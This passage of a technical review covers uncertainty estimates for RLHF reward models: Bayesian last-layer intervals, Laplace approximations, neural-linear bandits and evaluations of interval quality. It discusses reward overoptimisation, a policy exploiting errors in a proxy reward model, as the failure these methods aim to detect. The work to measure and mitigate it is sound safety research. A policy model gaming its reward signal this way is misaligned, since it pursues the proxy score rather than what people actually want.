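The width can be useful even if the theorem doesn't apply. A score that depends on a direction with little training data deserves less trust in any linear model, whether or not the network is infinitely wide. Zhang and colleagues also rely on experiments, in which the width rose as the reward model's score moved away from the gold reward. These results support using the width to detect when a policy is moving away from the reward model's training data, but they are little help in judging the size of the error in any one score.

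The choice of matrix can change which of two answers has the wider interval. In the politeness example, (0, 1) is eight times as uncertain as (1, 0) under M, but less than half as uncertain under H. H is the better choice even for a rough ranking, because it reflects only what people compared. Computing H from held-out comparisons also keeps the body's memorization of its training labels from distorting the ranking.

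A developer has to set the scale of the interval by measurement. Held-out comparisons can show whether a given b is large enough for answers like those in the training data, but policy training produces different answers and favours the ones that the reward model overrates. To estimate how often the interval fails on the trained policy's answers, the developer needs new human judgements of them.

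## The Bayesian route to the same interval

A Bayesian derivation leads to the same square root as the bandit proofs. It starts from a prior distribution over heads and gives the interval a scale that needs no tuning if the prior and the noise model are correct. Bandit experiments suggest that a Bayesian head on learned features makes good decisions, but the head ignores uncertainty about the features.

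### A Gaussian prior in the role of λ

Suppose again that people give each training answer a numerical score sᵢ = φ\*·eᵢ + ηᵢ, where the noise ηᵢ is normal with standard deviation R. The prior treats each head weight as normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed scores, and taking logarithms gives

$$-2R^2\log p(\phi\mid\text{data}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\phi\cdot e_i)^2 + \frac{R^2}{\tau^2}|\phi|^2 + \text{const}.$$

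This is the ridge-regression objective with λ = R²/τ². It is quadratic in φ with its minimum at φ̂, so completing the square turns the right-hand side into (φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) plus a constant. The posterior is therefore normal, and so is the reward of any answer:

$$\phi\mid\text{data} \sim \mathcal N(\hat\phi,\;R^2M^{-1}), \qquad \phi\cdot e\mid\text{data} \sim \mathcal N\big(\hat\phi\cdot e,\;R^2\,e^\top M^{-1}e\big).$$

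The standard deviation is R√(eᵀM⁻¹e), so a 95% credible interval is the earlier interval with b = 1.96R. The penalty λ now represents a belief about how large the weights are compared with the noise. It affects the fit in the same way as adding, for each feature axis, λ answers with a score of zero and a feature vector of length 1 along that axis.

### What the narrower interval gives up

In the earlier example with M = diag(100, 4) and R = 1, the credible intervals are ±0.20 for (1,0) and ±0.98 for (0,1). The confidence intervals were more than twice as wide, at ±0.45 and ±2.2. With 4,096 features and 100,000 answers, the Bayesian multiplier is still 1.96, compared with a proven radius of 116.

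The proven radius must hold for every possible true head and for all answers at once. The credible interval has 95% coverage only on average over heads drawn from the prior. If the prior is right in this sense, the interval keeps that coverage even for an answer chosen for its high score, without a factor of √d. The posterior already accounts for all the scores, so choosing an answer by its score adds no information about the head.

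Suppose 1,000 answers each have their own feature and one score, with R = τ = 1. Then M = 2I, and each answer's posterior mean is half its score, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the true rewards follow the prior, the highest score will be about 4.6, and the true reward of that answer will average 2.3, as the posterior predicts. If all the true rewards are zero, noise will produce a highest score of about 3.2, and the interval for that answer, 1.6 ± 1.4, will exclude the true value, zero. The confidence bound holds in both cases, but its half-length is at least 19. For a reward model, we cannot check the prior against the data in directions the data rarely cover, and policy training tends to move answers in those directions.

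The scale of the credible interval depends on R, which developers can estimate. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, give R² a prior and update it based on how well the head fits the scores. If the head predicts the scores badly, the estimate of R² rises and every interval widens by the same factor, even for answers the head predicts well. Learning the noise level also gives the posterior for φ heavier tails than a normal distribution. Zahavy and Mannor (2019), in *Neural Linear Bandits*, point out that these tails violate the conditions of the existing regret proofs, though the method works well in practice.

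If the statistical model is wrong, the credible interval can be far too narrow. If a dataset contains every label ten times, the data part of M grows tenfold and the interval shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, although the copies add no information. Treating the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine answers as independent comparisons also makes the interval too narrow. And if the true reward is not linear in the embedding, the posterior narrows around the best-fitting linear head as data accumulate. The confidence interval has the same faults, but its larger radius can absorb more error.

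### The Laplace approximation for comparisons

With comparisons, the posterior has no simple formula, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on its peak. If each weight has prior variance 1/λ, the negative logarithm of the posterior is the penalised Bradley–Terry loss ℓ(φ), up to a constant. The most probable head is therefore the usual fit φ̂. The gradient is zero there, which leaves only the second-order term:

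$$\ell(\phi)\approx\ell(\hat\phi)+\tfrac12(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top H(\phi-\hat\phi), \qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma'(\hat\phi\cdot\Delta_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top .$$

The approximate posterior is N(φ̂, H⁻¹). For two answers whose embeddings differ by v, the difference in reward has mean φ̂·v and standard deviation √(vᵀH⁻¹v). There is no R to estimate, because the Bradley–Terry model already determines how noisy each label is. There is also no factor of 1/κ, because H uses each comparison's own slope instead of the smallest possible one.

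The individual covariance M does not appear in this derivation, so the uncertainty about any feature that both answers share in every pair stays at its prior level.

Some methods leave out the weights σ′. With plenty of data, doubling b corrects for this if the answers in every comparison are evenly matched, but no single value of b works when some comparisons are more one-sided than others. Suppose λ = 1, 400 comparisons of evenly matched answers measure one feature, and another 400, in which one answer's reward is 4 points higher, measure a second. Without the weights, both features have a standard deviation of 0.05. With them, the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.35.

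The Laplace approximation itself is poor when one answer always wins. Suppose a single feature's weight has a prior standard deviation of 3, and the answer with the feature wins all 20 comparisons. The approximation gives a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.5 for the weight, while integrating the exact posterior numerically gives about 2.0 to 8.1. The data rule out a small weight but hardly distinguish a large weight from a very large one. The approximate interval is too cautious at the lower end and not cautious enough at the upper end.

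### Averaging over the posterior

The posterior also changes the predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the predicted lead is 2 points, which gives a probability of 88%, but the lead has a standard deviation of 2. If it were equally likely to be 0 or 4, the probabilities would be 50% and 98%, which average 74%. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, a standard approximation is

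$$\mathbb E[\sigma(z)]\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right),$$

which gives 78% here. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability would stay at 88%. Averaging pulls uncertain predictions towards one half because the sigmoid flattens out, so an extra 2 points of lead raise the probability by less than losing 2 points lowers it.

This makes the probabilities better reflect the uncertainty without changing which answer is favoured or lowering any rewards. The posterior mean of a reward is still φ̂·e, so someone maximising expected reward would ignore the interval's width. Subtracting a multiple of the width or the variance needs a further reason, such as risk aversion or doubts about the prior.

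### Bayesian heads in bandits

Riquelme and colleagues used Thompson sampling to test whether better posteriors lead to better decisions. In each round, this method draws a model at random from the posterior and takes the action that looks best under that model. Actions with uncertain rewards sometimes look best, so the method tries them.

The NeuralLinear algorithm trains a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and fits a separate Bayesian linear regression on the last layer for each action. It updates the regressions after every round but retrains the network only every 20 rounds, then recomputes the features of all past inputs.

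They compared it with:

- variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to all the network's weights, and the related method of expectation propagation
- dropout, which switches off random neurons
- Monte Carlo methods, which take samples of the weights during noisy training
- the bootstrap, an ensemble of networks
- random noise added to the weights
- Gaussian processes
- a network that always takes the action with the highest prediction
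- several linear models on the raw inputs

The tasks were eight bandits built from real datasets, with 50 runs each, and a synthetic problem. Most methods had one version with settings guessed in advance and two tuned versions. The table shows the untuned versions and gives regret as a percentage of the regret from random choices. The mean rank is out of more than 50 variants.

| Method | Mean rank | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
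|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression on raw inputs | 13.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 61.9 |
| NeuralLinear | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 75.4 |
| Bootstrap, ten networks | 22.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 73.4 |
| Network without exploration | 28.7 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 69.9 |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 66.2 |
| Variational inference | 39.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 71.4 |

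NeuralLinear matched an ensemble of ten networks while training only one. A version tuned on Statlog had a mean rank of 17.4, the best of any neural method. But Bayesian regression on the raw inputs ranked higher, because several datasets hardly needed learned features. Riquelme and colleagues also found that the randomness of ordinary training often provided enough exploration.

The synthetic "wheel" problem was harder. One action always gives a reward of about 1.2, and the others usually give 1.0, but for inputs near the edge of a circle one of them gives 50. A learner that settles on the safe action early never finds the large reward. NeuralLinear was probably the best method, with a little over a tenth of the regret of the plain network and most of its variants. The bootstrap did about as badly as the plain network, possibly because its members mostly chose the safe action.

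Riquelme and colleagues suggest that NeuralLinear did well because it separates learning features from estimating uncertainty. Given the features, its posterior is exact, whereas variational inference learns the uncertainty gradually, so the agent makes decisions before that learning has finished. They checked this on a linear model, for which they could compute the best variational approximation exactly. Longer training brought the learned approximation closer to the best one, but it never matched it. Too little training did much more harm than the variational approximation itself.

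They also tested two ways to save memory by keeping only the diagonal of a matrix. On Statlog, a linear model with fixed noise had a regret of 7.6% with the full matrix, 7.5% with the diagonal of M, and 51.3% with the diagonal of M⁻¹. A developer who can't store the full matrix should therefore drop the off-diagonal entries before inverting it.

All these experiments measured the quality of decisions but did not check the intervals. Recomputing the features also breaks the earlier condition that each embedding come before its noise.

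### Losing old information when the features change

NeuralLinear has to store every past input, because retraining changes the features and the old matrix no longer matches them. Zahavy and Mannor limited the learner to 100 stored examples per action. On Statlog, regret jumped after each retraining, because actions the learner had already ruled out looked uncertain again.

Their remedy, likelihood matching, carries the old uncertainty over to the new features. It looks for a matrix A to replace M⁻¹ such that, for every stored input,

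$$e_{\text{new}}^\top A\,e_{\text{new}} = e_{\text{old}}^\top M_{\text{old}}^{-1}\,e_{\text{old}},$$

with the restriction that A never gives a negative variance. The network's current head weights serve as the new prior mean. This improved on the other limited-memory versions on eight of ten datasets. The justification assumes that every version of the features can express the reward exactly, and Zahavy and Mannor concede that a learner with such features would have no need to keep learning them.

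Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, developed a faster version and compared it with other ways of handling old data on 11 datasets. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best method on each dataset scores 1, the averages were:

| Treatment of old data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Likelihood matching with limited memory | 0.917 |
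| Store everything and recompute the features | 0.914 |
| Keep adding new features to the old matrix | 0.832 |
| Limited memory with no correction | 0.588 |

Neural-LinUCB also adds new features to a matrix built from earlier ones, which is safe only if the features barely change. Nabati and colleagues found that the neural tangent kernel changed during much of training in networks with 50 to 1,024 neurons per layer, though less in the larger ones.

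Reward-model developers can usually avoid this problem, because they still have the comparisons and can recompute H in one pass. The problem would affect a developer who keeps updating a reward model but has to delete old conversations, for example to protect privacy.

### Which weights are uncertain

Bayesian methods for neural networks differ mainly in which weights they treat as uncertain. If the posterior covariance of those weights is Σ, the variance of the reward is approximately

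$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)]\approx g^\top\Sigma\,g ,$$

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the uncertain weights. For the head alone, the gradient of φ·e is just e, which gives the last-layer formula. NeuralUCB uses a similar expression with the gradient of the whole network.

*Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) defines a Bayesian last layer as a network with fixed hidden weights and a probability distribution over the output weights. The posterior stays small because it covers only the output weights. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) need a distribution over only about 512 weights to choose which answers people compare.

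*Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) covers regression and two kinds of classification with learned features, again with a posterior for the last layer only. Variational methods generally approximate the posterior with a distribution from a simple family, fitting that distribution's parameters by gradient descent. The training objective combines a term for fit to the data with a penalty for distance from the prior. Developers can therefore learn the body and the uncertainty of the head together, whereas a Laplace approximation is computed after training.

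**Low-rank adapters.** Developers often fine-tune a large model by freezing each weight matrix W and learning a small correction BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply the Laplace approximation to these adapter weights, so their variance includes some uncertainty about the hidden layers. They subtract a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from each reward. (Their printed formula for Σ has the wrong sign on λI.)

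Yang and colleagues tested the method with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, a proxy of 70 million and a policy of 1.4 billion. The policy generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold reward of the answers chosen by the plain proxy eventually fell as n grew, and both penalties made this decline smaller. An ensemble also beat the plain proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. They conclude that the method also helps in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

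Their penalty uses the uncertainty of each reward separately, including uncertainty about the overall reward level for a prompt, which comparisons do not determine. Suppose this level contributes a variance of 4 to every answer to a prompt, and two answers have further, independent variances of 0.1 and 1. Their standard deviations are then 2.02 and 2.24, a gap of 0.2. Without the shared variance, they would be 0.32 and 1, a gap of 0.7. The earlier remedy of measuring each answer against a reference answer would remove the shared variance.

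If developers leave dropout on after training, repeated predictions for the same input differ, and their spread is a rough measure of uncertainty about the whole network. Each answer requires several passes through the network. Zahavy and Mannor cite earlier work showing that this spread does not shrink properly as data accumulate, which makes it a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the wheel problem, untuned dropout did worse than the plain network.

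*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward itself as a random variable and infers its posterior from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is in use. A user can therefore change what the model rewards without retraining it.

### The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) makes both the features and the head random. The network turns each answer's embedding into a distribution over a list θ of non-negative factors, and a second list Φ holds one non-negative weight for each factor. The reward is θ·Φ. Priors favour values near zero, so only a few factors should be active for any answer and misleading factors should lose their weight. The paper treats the randomness in θ as aleatoric uncertainty and the randomness in Φ as epistemic.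 The body's weights remain fixed numbers after training.

With 40,000 training comparisons, the method improved accuracy on four tests:

| Base model and test | Standard reward model | Bayesian non-negative model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, held-out comparisons | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B, HHH Alignment | 70.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemma 2B, MT-Bench | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 2B, RewardBench | 64.5% | 72.5% |
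| Gemma 2 2B, held-out comparisons | 74.5% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, RewardBench | 75.7% | 79.7% |

The gains were smaller for stronger models. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters improved from 93.1% to 93.6% on RewardBench. The method also reduced length bias. On examples where the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.49 to 0.12.

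The policy-training results are weaker than the reported averages suggest. Duan and colleagues report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.83% to 74.98% for one language model and from 55.68% to 62.25% for another. But the starting models' individual scores in the same table average 67.51% and 62.08%, so the gains were about 7.5 points and 0.2 points. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of the larger gain. For the second language model, four of the five competing reward models led to higher average accuracy. In a separate blind test on 50 prompts, two human experts preferred the trained version of the first model 51% of the time and the starting version 31%.

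It is also unclear how Bayesian the trained model is. Its objective multiplies the penalty for departing from the priors by a factor η. Bayes' rule corresponds to η = 1, but Duan and colleagues use η = 0.00001. If their loss is an average over 40,000 comparisons, that factor is roughly right for Φ, which all the comparisons share, but far too small for θ, which is separate for each answer. The main experiments measure accuracy and robustness but do not test whether the model's uncertainty matches its errors. The improvements may therefore come more from sparse, non-negative features than from a good posterior.

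### What a posterior over the head leaves out

If the body's weights w are uncertain too, the variance of a reward has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \mathbb E_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid w)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb E[r\mid w]\big).$$

A head-only posterior estimates the variance from the head using a single body and leaves out the variance between bodies. Suppose two bodies explain the comparisons equally well, but one predicts a reward of 1 for a new answer and the other predicts 3, and uncertainty in the head gives each prediction a standard deviation of 0.3. A developer who trained only one body would report 0.3, but the full standard deviation is 1.04.

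The missing part can matter even for answers that lie between groups of training data. Suppose 50 training answers are short, with embedding (1, −1), and 50 are long, with embedding (1, 1). With λ = 1, M is diag(101, 101), so both groups have a width of 0.14b. A medium-length answer with embedding (1, 0) has a width of only 0.10b, although nobody has scored an answer of that length. The width is smaller because, with a linear head, the predicted reward must change steadily from short to long, and under that constraint the reward is known best in the middle. Another body might have learned a feature for medium length, and the training data would provide no information about its weight.

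This happens with any matrix M because √(eᵀM⁻¹e) is a measure of length, so the width at the midpoint of two embeddings is never greater than the average of their widths. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) therefore includes datasets with gaps in the middle to test "in-between" uncertainty. A posterior that also covers the hidden weights can detect such a gap, since the gradient for a medium-length answer need not lie midway between the gradients for short and long ones.

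A posterior over adapter weights captures only part of the missing uncertainty. It covers small changes around one fine-tuned network and treats the pretrained weights as fixed, so it cannot account for the disagreement that Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

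## Tests of whether the bound tracks the reward model's error

In simulations, the width of the last-layer interval rises during policy training as the reward model increasingly overrates the policy's answers. These simulations do not show how often the interval contains the true reward, or whether, among answers written at the same stage of training, the overrated ones have wider intervals. Both are hard to test because nobody can observe the true reward. Researchers either use a larger model's scores in its place or check predictions against held-out comparisons, which record only which answer was preferred.

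### A larger model in place of the truth

Zhang and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' simulation to two datasets, Anthropic's HH conversations and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. For each dataset they did the following:

1. Train a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters on half of the human comparisons.
2. Relabel the same comparisons by drawing each winner at random from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, then mislabel 30% of the pairs.
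3. Train a proxy reward model with 7 billion parameters on the new labels.
4. Train a 7-billion-parameter policy against the proxy for 1,500 steps, using prompts from the other half of the data and no KL penalty, so that overoptimisation is as severe as possible.
5. Every 10 steps, save the policy's answers and compute the gold reward, the proxy reward and the last-layer width.

On both datasets the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward eventually fell, and the width generally rose as the two diverged. Zhang and colleagues compared the width with the disagreement within two ensembles. One consisted of three models with 7 billion parameters each, which need about three times the memory of the single proxy. The other consisted of three models with 3 billion parameters each, which together are only slightly larger than the proxy. The Pearson correlation between each measure and the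 gap between proxy and gold rewards, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, was:

| Measure of uncertainty | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer width | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The width tracked the gap at least as well as an ensemble that takes about three times the computing resources to run. The small ensemble, made of models with 3 billion parameters, failed on TL;DR, where its disagreement tended to fall as the gap grew, and using five members instead of three did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models of this size learn the preferences less well. The small ensemble may also have been at a disadvantage because the gap appears to be the error of the 7B proxy, which was not one of its members.

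### Two quantities that rise together

Correlations this high would be surprising for individual answers, so they probably describe averages over the answers saved at each step. Averages can correlate almost perfectly just because both quantities rise during training. Suppose the average width rises steadily from 1 to 2.5 over the 1,500 steps and the average error from 0 to 3. Suppose also that within each step, the widths have a standard deviation of 0.5, the errors have a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. If each average covers 500 answers, the correlation between the averages is 0.99. For individual answers pooled from the whole run it is 0.26, and for answers from the same step it is zero.

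The published correlations do not test whether the width distinguishes between answers that the policy writes at about the same time. A developer who only wants to know when to stop training does not need this and can use the trend in the average width, but a developer who subtracts each answer's width from its reward does need it, because reinforcement learning favours some of those answers over others.

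The trend alone is still some evidence that the width tracks the error, because not every measure of uncertainty follows it. The small ensemble's did not on TL;DR, for example. But the number of training steps also rises throughout, and the KL divergence from the starting policy, which developers often compute anyway, usually does too. Gao and colleagues had already found that the gold reward follows a regular curve as a function of that divergence. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the width predicts the error better than the KL divergence does.

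The correlations also do not help in choosing the radius b, since multiplying every width by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. Intervals 50 times too narrow would have the same correlation of 0.994. Testing the size of the intervals would require counting how often they contain the gold reward, and Zhang and colleagues do not report this coverage rate.

The mislabelled pairs would complicate that count. Suppose the gold model scores one answer 4 points above another, and so prefers it 98.2% of the time. If mislabelling means reversing the label, this answer wins only 69.3% of the recorded comparisons. A reward model fitted to many comparisons of these two answers would put the gap at 0.8 points instead of 4. The interval could miss the gold reward because the two models use different scales, and more data would not help. A fair test would have to correct for the mislabelling.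 It would also have to compare differences between answers, because the overall level of each model's rewards is arbitrary.

The gold model is also a limited stand-in for people. It learned from the same prompts and answers as the proxy, and both are LLaMA-family models. When the policy writes something unlike the training data, the gold model also extrapolates. If both models overrate such an answer, the proxy's score counts as correct in the simulation.

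### A Gaussian process on the same embeddings

Zhang and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that predicts an answer's reward from training answers with similar embeddings. They measured similarity with the function

$$k(e,e') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|e-e'|^2}{2l^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to zero for embeddings much more than a distance l apart. The variance of the predicted reward is

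$$k(e,e) - k_e^\top\,(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,k_e ,$$

where the vector k_e lists the similarities between the new answer and each training answer, K contains the similarities between the training answers, and σ_n² is the noise variance. The variance is 1 where there are no data nearby, and training answers with similar embeddings reduce it. Replacing k with the dot product e·e′ gives Bayesian linear regression, and so the same square root as the last-layer width.

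The Gaussian process can assign high uncertainty to gaps in the data where a linear head assigns low uncertainty. In the earlier example with 50 short answers and 50 long ones, the last-layer width was smallest for an answer of medium length, although nobody had scored one. With l = 0.3 and a noise variance of 1, the Gaussian process gives a standard deviation of 0.14 for both groups and almost exactly 1 for the medium-length answer.

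On HH, the Gaussian process performed about as well as the last-layer width. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, although the proxy and gold rewards still agreed. The last-layer width did not rise sharply over those steps, which is the main reason Zhang and colleagues chose it.

Three limitations weaken this comparison. First, the Gaussian process used only 2,000 training answers, about 1% of those available for HH, so an answer could look unfamiliar only because the sample left out similar ones. Using all 153,000 would have required a matrix with more than 23 billion entries. Second, high uncertainty about a correct prediction is not necessarily a mistake, because a reward model's prediction for an unfamiliar answer can be correct by chance, and a good interval should still be wide in that case. Third, Zhang and colleagues used the gold rewards to choose between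 the two methods, so those rewards cannot provide an independent test of the choice.

### A harder test, one comparison at a time

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether an ensemble's disagreement predicts its error on individual comparisons. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons of summaries in their training data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels sampled from those probabilities. Every member started from the same pretrained language model with a new random head, and in most ensembles, each member also trained on its own random half of the comparisons.

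For each pair of summaries, Gleave and Irving measured the error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the true probabilities, and the uncertainty as the members' disagreement (the variance of their predictions). The Spearman rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42. They squared the higher figure and concluded that disagreement explains at most about 13% of the variation in error. In a separate experiment, using disagreement to choose which pairs to label gave no significant improvement over choosing at random.

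Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would have a correlation well below 1 in this test, because high uncertainty makes a large error more likely but does not guarantee one. Suppose half of the errors come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and half from one with a standard deviation of 2, and an ideal method identifies which distribution each error comes from. An error from the more uncertain half is larger than one from the other half only 70% of the time, and the Spearman correlation is 0.35. The largest ensemble achieved almost the same correlation, 0.36, which would be an excellent result if the pairs differed little in their true uncertainty but a poor one if they differed greatly. The rise from 0.25 to 0.36 shows that part of the shortfall came from the noise of having few members.

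Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models sharing a pretraining seed make more similar errors, which supports this explanation. The last-layer width avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on diversity between models, but it would not necessarily track error better. Zhang and colleagues' correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are not comparable with 0.36 because they come from a policy that moved steadily away from the training data and probably describe averages.

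The ensembles' combined probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that summaries given a certain chance of winning won about that often. A reward model's probabilities can therefore be accurate overall and still poorly indicate which of its predictions are wrong.

### Checking bounds against held-out comparisons

*RewardUQ* avoids a simulated truth and checks each method against real comparisons that the reward model has not seen. It covers four ways of estimating uncertainty:

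- A Bayesian linear head on a frozen body, with the width √(eᵀH⁻¹e) derived earlier.
- An ensemble of 20 small neural networks that take the frozen embedding as their input.
- An ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head, so that training also changes the features.
- Dropout in a policy trained directly on comparisons. The reward is proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable the trained policy makes an answer than the original model did, and 20 random patterns of switched-off neurons give 20 estimates.

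Each method produces an interval around each answer's reward. To bound the chance that answer y beats answer y′, *RewardUQ* combines opposite ends of the two intervals:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = \sigma\big(r_{\text{upper}}(y)-r_{\text{lower}}(y')\big), \qquad p_{\text{lower}} = \sigma\big(r_{\text{lower}}(y)-r_{\text{upper}}(y')\big).$$

If the rewards are 1.0 and 0.5 and each interval extends 0.3 in both directions, the predicted probability is 62%, with bounds of 48% and 75%.

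A single comparison cannot show whether those bounds are right, because it records a win or a loss and not a probability. The paper therefore groups pairs with similar upper bounds and checks whether y wins more often than the bound permits. The expected bound calibration error is

$$\text{EBCE} \approx \sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\max\big(f_m - u_m,\;0\big),$$

where group m contains n_m of the n pairs, f_m is the fraction of them that y wins, and u_m is their average upper bound. If u_m is 80% and y wins 85% of the time, the group contributes 5 points, weighted by its size. If y wins 70% of the time, the group contributes nothing. Each pair enters the calculation in both orders, so the error for lower bounds is the same and needs no separate score.

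### Why useless intervals can pass

Very wide intervals always pass this test. If the interval around each reward extends 5 points each way, the upper bound for the pair above is 99.997%. Since no group can win more than 100% of the time, the error is practically zero, even though the bounds permit almost any outcome.

Zero-width intervals can also pass. Their upper bound is the predicted probability, so a reward model with well-calibrated probabilities gets an EBCE near zero without estimating epistemic uncertainty. Because each pair appears in both orders, the EBCE of a model with zero-width intervals is exactly half its ordinary calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

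Grouping can also hide wrong bounds, so EBCE can be low even when the bounds fail to contain many of the individual probabilities. Suppose a group has an upper bound of 80%, but y's true chance of winning is 95% in half of the pairs and 55% in the other half. The bound is wrong for half of the pairs, but y wins 75% of the time overall, so the group contributes no error.

For this reason the paper also counts confident predictions. It calls a prediction confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap, and correct if the preferred answer has the higher reward. Let A be the share of pairs that the model predicts correctly, C the share that it predicts correctly and confidently, and W the share that it predicts wrongly but confidently. The ranking score is

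$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{C}{A+\alpha(1-A)} - \frac{W}{(1-A)+\alpha A} .$$

With α = 0, the score is the fraction of correct predictions that are confident minus the fraction of wrong predictions that are confident, and accuracy itself earns nothing. With α = 1, it is simply C − W, which favours accurate models. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise. The table applies the score to some hypothetical intervals for a model that predicts 800 of 1,000 comparisons correctly:

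| Intervals | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| So wide that all of them overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated to the errors, half confident | 400 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Cautious | 300 | 10 | 0.33 |
| No width at all | 800 | 200 | 0.40 |
| Informative | 500 | 20 | 0.54 |

Intervals that always overlap rightly score zero, and the informative intervals score highest. But a model with no uncertainty estimate scores higher than the cautious intervals, whose confident predictions are correct 97% of the time. A developer who wants to avoid exploitable errors might well prefer the cautious intervals. Greater accuracy alone also raises the score. If the model predicted 900 comparisons correctly, zero-width intervals would score 0.62.

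### What *RewardUQ* found

*RewardUQ* started from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. It tested the adapter and dropout methods only up to 4 billion parameters because they needed more computation. It trained each method on three sets of comparisons: UltraFeedback (about 62,000), a Skywork collection (77,000) and the data for the Tulu 3 language model (273,000). The final test used RewardBench, a benchmark that covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

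The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most cases, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both trained on UltraFeedback. The paper therefore does not recommend one method for every case. The learning rate and other hyperparameters of every method were tuned on UltraFeedback, so the Bayesian head's lead on the other two datasets may be partly due to hyperparameters that transfer well.

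Methods that start from the Skywork models consistently had higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions than those that start from Qwen 3, and the two methods with frozen bodies gained the most. This is only weak evidence that the widths improved, because higher accuracy raises the ranking score even when the widths are unrelated to the errors. One of the three training sets also comes from Skywork's developers, so the Skywork models may already have been trained on some of its comparisons.

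Increasing model size brought diminishing gains. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence, since confident mistakes fell more slowly with size than confident correct predictions rose. The EBCE mostly stayed below 0.04, but it jumped for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. An interval can pass this test easily, so the low values are only weak evidence for the bounds, but the jump is a clear sign of failure.

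The results also depend on the multiplier the paper applies to each standard deviation, which is 2 for the ensemble of small networks and for dropout, but only 0.5 for the Bayesian head. Both scores change with this multiplier, so it may explain part of the difference between methods. In the earlier notation, the Bayesian head has b = 0.5. Because its matrix H leaves out the Bradley–Terry weights, an interval of that size around a single difference between evenly matched answers would contain the true value only about 20% of the time. The paper's bounds are wider because they add two separate widths.

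The printed formulas for the Bayesian head also use λ inconsistently. The fit adds the penalty to the average loss per comparison, but H adds λI to a sum over all comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, one of the tuned values, the term in H that matches the fit would be 620I, not 0.01I. For an embedding of length 1 in a direction that the comparisons never measured, H as printed gives a standard deviation of 10, whereas the matching term would give 0.04. If the software follows the printed formulas, the widths in those directions are far larger than the fit's prior implies, which may be one reason a small multiplier worked well.

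RewardBench also contains no answers from a policy that has trained against the reward model under test, so good results there do not show that an interval would hold during policy training. *RewardUQ* left out policy training to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning.

### Measured coverage

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, measured how often an interval contains the true reward. They extend the Bradley–Terry model to raters who differ in reliability. A rater with characteristics x prefers answer 1 to answer 0 with probability

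$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,[\,r_1-r_0\,]\big),$$

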